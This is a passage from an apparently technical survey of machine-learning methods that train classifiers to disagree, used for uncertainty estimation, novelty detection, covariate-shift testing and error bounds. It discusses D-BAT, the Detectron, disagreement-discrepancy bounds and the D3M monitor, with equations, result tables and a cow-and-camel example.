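$$t \cdot \text{one} + (1-t) \cdot \text{zero}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2$$

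The image is an ordinary zero at $t=0$ and an ordinary one at $t=1$. It blends the two digits between these values, and outside them it exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other. A good ensemble should be certain when $t$ is near 0 or 1 and uncertain elsewhere.

D-BAT and plain ensembles both classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Over 20 runs, the plain ensembles gave uncertain predictions only near the boundary between the digits, while D-BAT also gave them for images far from it.

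The second experiment used ensembles of four larger networks, which learned five CIFAR-10 classes and were trained to disagree on photographs of the other five. The test images came from the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. The experiment compared D-BAT with a plain ensemble and with MC-Dropout, which averages repeated predictions from one network, with some of its units randomly switched off each time.

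D-BAT usually gave its predicted class a probability below 0.7, whereas the plain ensemble and MC-Dropout often gave theirs a probability above 0.9. D-BAT's accuracy on the five familiar classes was still similar, at 91.2% compared with 92% for the plain ensemble and 90.4% for MC-Dropout.

But only D-BAT had trained on unfamiliar images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from disagreement. A single network trained to give equal probabilities to every class on the same images might have done as well. The reported probabilities also cover only unfamiliar images, so they don't show whether D-BAT became less confident about familiar ones.

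### Detecting new classes

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, look for images of classes that nobody has labeled yet, such as X-rays of a new disease. They start with several copies of a trained classifier and give each copy a different class $c$. Each copy then trains on the source data and on the whole unlabeled set, with every unlabeled image labeled $c$. Apart from scaling, the loss is

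$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\ln f_c(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{x\in U} -\ln f_c(c \mid x)$$

One copy might learn to label the unlabeled photographs "cow" and another "camel". If some of the photographs show horses, the copies can easily label them differently, because no source label contradicts either answer. For a cow on grass, the "camel" copy also sees many similar source photographs labeled "cow", so it learns the wrong label only late in training. Training therefore stops when accuracy on held-out source photographs is highest, at which point the copies should disagree mostly about the horses.

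Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable point to stop training exists for a two-layer network if the images form separate clusters of similar size and few images in each cluster have wrong labels. Their method trains the copies to give constant answers on the unlabeled set, which DivDis uses its regularizer to discourage. The copies could also disagree on a cow on sand even if none of them had learned the animal rule.

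The researchers split three image datasets into familiar and new classes and trained three copies on each. The table compares the AUC for ranking new images above familiar ones with that of a plain ensemble and that of a classifier, also trained with early stopping, that learns to tell source images from unlabeled ones. The last column gives the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the new images.

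| Dataset | Plain ensemble | Source-or-unlabeled classifier | Trained disagreement | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 59% |

The source-or-unlabeled classifier uses the same data, so its lower scores suggest that disagreement itself helps. On house numbers, a method that knew the share of new images in the unlabeled set scored slightly higher, at 0.96. On a medical benchmark, trained disagreement averaged 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method.

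In the three dataset splits, half of the unlabeled images belonged to new classes. The method also worked with other proportions, but Țifrea and colleagues don't recommend it for very rare outliers or for real-time detection.

### Testing for a harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ask whether a whole sample of new inputs differs from the source data in a way that could make a deployed classifier $f$ unreliable. Their test, called the Detectron, trains new classifiers to fit the source labels and contradict $f$ on the sample. For $n$ new inputs and $N$ classes, each new classifier $g$ minimizes, apart from scaling,

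$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\ln g(y\mid x) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{x\in U}\Big(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\ne f(x)} \ln g(c\mid x)\Big)$$

The weight $1/(n+1)$ is meant to ensure that disagreement never justifies an error on source data. If one correct source answer is worth 1, disagreeing on all $n$ new inputs is worth only $n/(n+1)$. Because the actual losses are logarithmic, the weight doesn't guarantee this, so training also stops if accuracy on held-out source data drops by more than 5%.

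The test trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each on the inputs where none of the earlier ones disagreed with $f$. It then measures the share of inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with $f$. It repeats this procedure on 100 samples of unused source data and raises an alarm if the new sample produces more disagreement than 95% of those samples do. Because the comparison samples go through the same training, the test accounts for disagreement that the training would produce even without a shift.

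A second version averages the predictions of $f$ and the new classifiers and compares the entropies of these averages. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, the tests detected the following shares of real shifts:

| Shift | New inputs | Best competing method | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 10 | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 50 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
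| CIFAR-10, recollected photographs | 10 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, recollected photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Heart disease, other health systems | 10 | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease, other health systems | 50 | 98% | 82% | 100% |

The advantage is largest on Camelyon17 with only ten images. But the test depends on how long the classifiers train. On the CIFAR photographs, the gap between shifted and ordinary data peaked after about 50 training batches. With much longer training, the classifiers learned to disagree on almost everything in both samples.

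The test also assumes that classifiers of the same type as $f$ can express the relevant alternatives. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if this family of classifiers is too limited.

With more than two classes, their loss is lowest when $g$ spreads its probability evenly over every class except the one $f$ predicts. Suppose $f$ predicts "cow", and $g$ assigns 98% to "camel" and 1% each to "cow" and "horse". The loss is 2.31, although $g$ clearly disagrees with $f$. It would be 0.69 if $g$ split its probability equally between "camel" and "horse".

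The loss from Marchant and colleagues, $-\ln(1-g(f(x)\mid x))$, is only 0.01 for the first prediction because it doesn't depend on how $g$ divides the remaining probability. They reran the heart disease test with five levels of severity instead of two classes. Their loss raised the shift-detection AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20.

### Bounding the error

Rosenfeld and Garg estimate how often a classifier $h$ could be wrong on new data. They train a second model $h'$, the critic, to agree with $h$ on source inputs and disagree with it on unlabeled ones. The error of $h$ on the new data equals its source error plus its disagreement discrepancy with the correct labeling. They don't know that labeling, so they assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

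$$e_U(h) \le \hat e_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_U)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_S n_U}}$$

where $e_U(h)$ is the error on new data, $\hat e_S(h)$ is the measured source error and $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's measured discrepancy. The last term allows for sampling error, with $n_S$ source inputs and $n_U$ unlabeled ones.

Suppose $h$ classifies cows and camels by the background and the critic classifies them by the animal. The source error is zero, and the discrepancy with the balanced unlabeled set is 0.5. With 1,000 source inputs, 1,000 unlabeled inputs and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 0.11, so the bound is 61%. If the animal rule is correct, the true error on the unlabeled set is 50%.

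The next table compares versions of the bound with the most accurate competing estimate, which uses the classifier's confidence. The critic can use either the network's features or only its output scores. A bound holds if the true error doesn't exceed it.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Bounds that held |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
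| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Confidence-based estimate | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

These figures exclude networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. That training leaves a critic fewer differences between source and target to use, and the version with output scores gave a valid bound for these networks only 75% of the time.

Simplicity bias could cause the same problem. If $h$ had discarded every feature of the animal, the critic could use only the background and would find almost no discrepancy. The bound could then be little more than the sampling term even if $h$ were wrong on half the new images. None of the 11 datasets in the study has a known complete correlation, so the results don't test this case.

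When Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, their own loss produced more reliable bounds than the original loss. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than $\delta$ allowed when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates within the limit, but they left out the networks with indistinguishable features. Marchant and colleagues included such networks, which may explain the difference.

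*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tries to make the bounds less pessimistic. Where source and unlabeled inputs look alike, the original objective rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell the two datasets apart and weights disagreement on each unlabeled input by the predicted probability that the input came from the unlabeled set. The paper reports tighter bounds that remain reliable.

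In the cow and camel example, with equally large datasets, a cow on grass is twice as common in the source data as in the unlabeled set, so its weight is 1/3. A cow on sand has a weight of 1. The same weighting could help D-BAT. At a mix rate of 0.5, wrong answers on matching inputs start to lower D-BAT's total loss when the disagreement weight reaches 2, and the weighting would raise that threshold to 6.

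### When is a wrong model useful?

An error bound can hold even when the critic disagrees with $h$ because the critic is wrong. If the critic uses a bluish tint to reverse $h$'s answers on every unlabeled photograph, the bound rises to at least 100%, which is true but useless. Such a critic doesn't help a designer find the animal rule.

| Purpose | If models disagree by making mistakes | If models disagree too little |
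|---|---|---|
| Finding another rule | The new model is useless | The new model repeats the first rule |
| Bounding the error | The bound is true but too high | The bound may be false |
| Testing for a shift | Calibration helps if the same mistakes occur on source samples | The test misses the shift |
| Detecting new classes | Familiar images cause false alarms | New images go unnoticed |

A good result on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another. The Detectron's success on Camelyon17 shows that classifiers can disagree more on images from a new hospital, but it doesn't show that any of them has learned a better way to recognize tumors.

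### False alarms

The Detectron's calibration controls the false alarm rate only when the new inputs come from the source distribution. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner whose images are slightly bluer but just as easy to classify. New classifiers could fit the old images and contradict the deployed classifier on the new ones, so the test might raise an alarm. The alarm would reflect a real change in the images, but the deployed classifier would still work. The weighting from Mishra and Liu wouldn't help, because the tint distinguishes every new image from the old ones, so each would get full weight.

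*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor designed to ignore harmless shifts. D3M trains a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. It draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set differs from the network's average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate on deployment data is unusually high compared with the rates on samples of held-out source data.

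D3M doesn't train on the new inputs, so its training doesn't reward it for using a bluish tint to disagree. It also doesn't need the source data after deployment. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, it detects harmful changes and resists flagging harmless ones. They also report few false alarms in tests that included hospital records.

Predictions from one network tend to agree, so D3M adds randomness when it samples the labels. If the network has confidently learned only the background rule, most of the sampled labels for a cow on sand may still be "camel", and D3M could miss the problem.

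False alarms on individual images matter most when new classes are rare. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly X-rays show a new disease, and the detector from Țifrea and colleagues performs as it did on CIFAR-10. A threshold that caught 95% of the X-rays showing the disease would also flag about 426 of the other 990, so experts would have to examine about 435 X-rays to find nine or ten cases.
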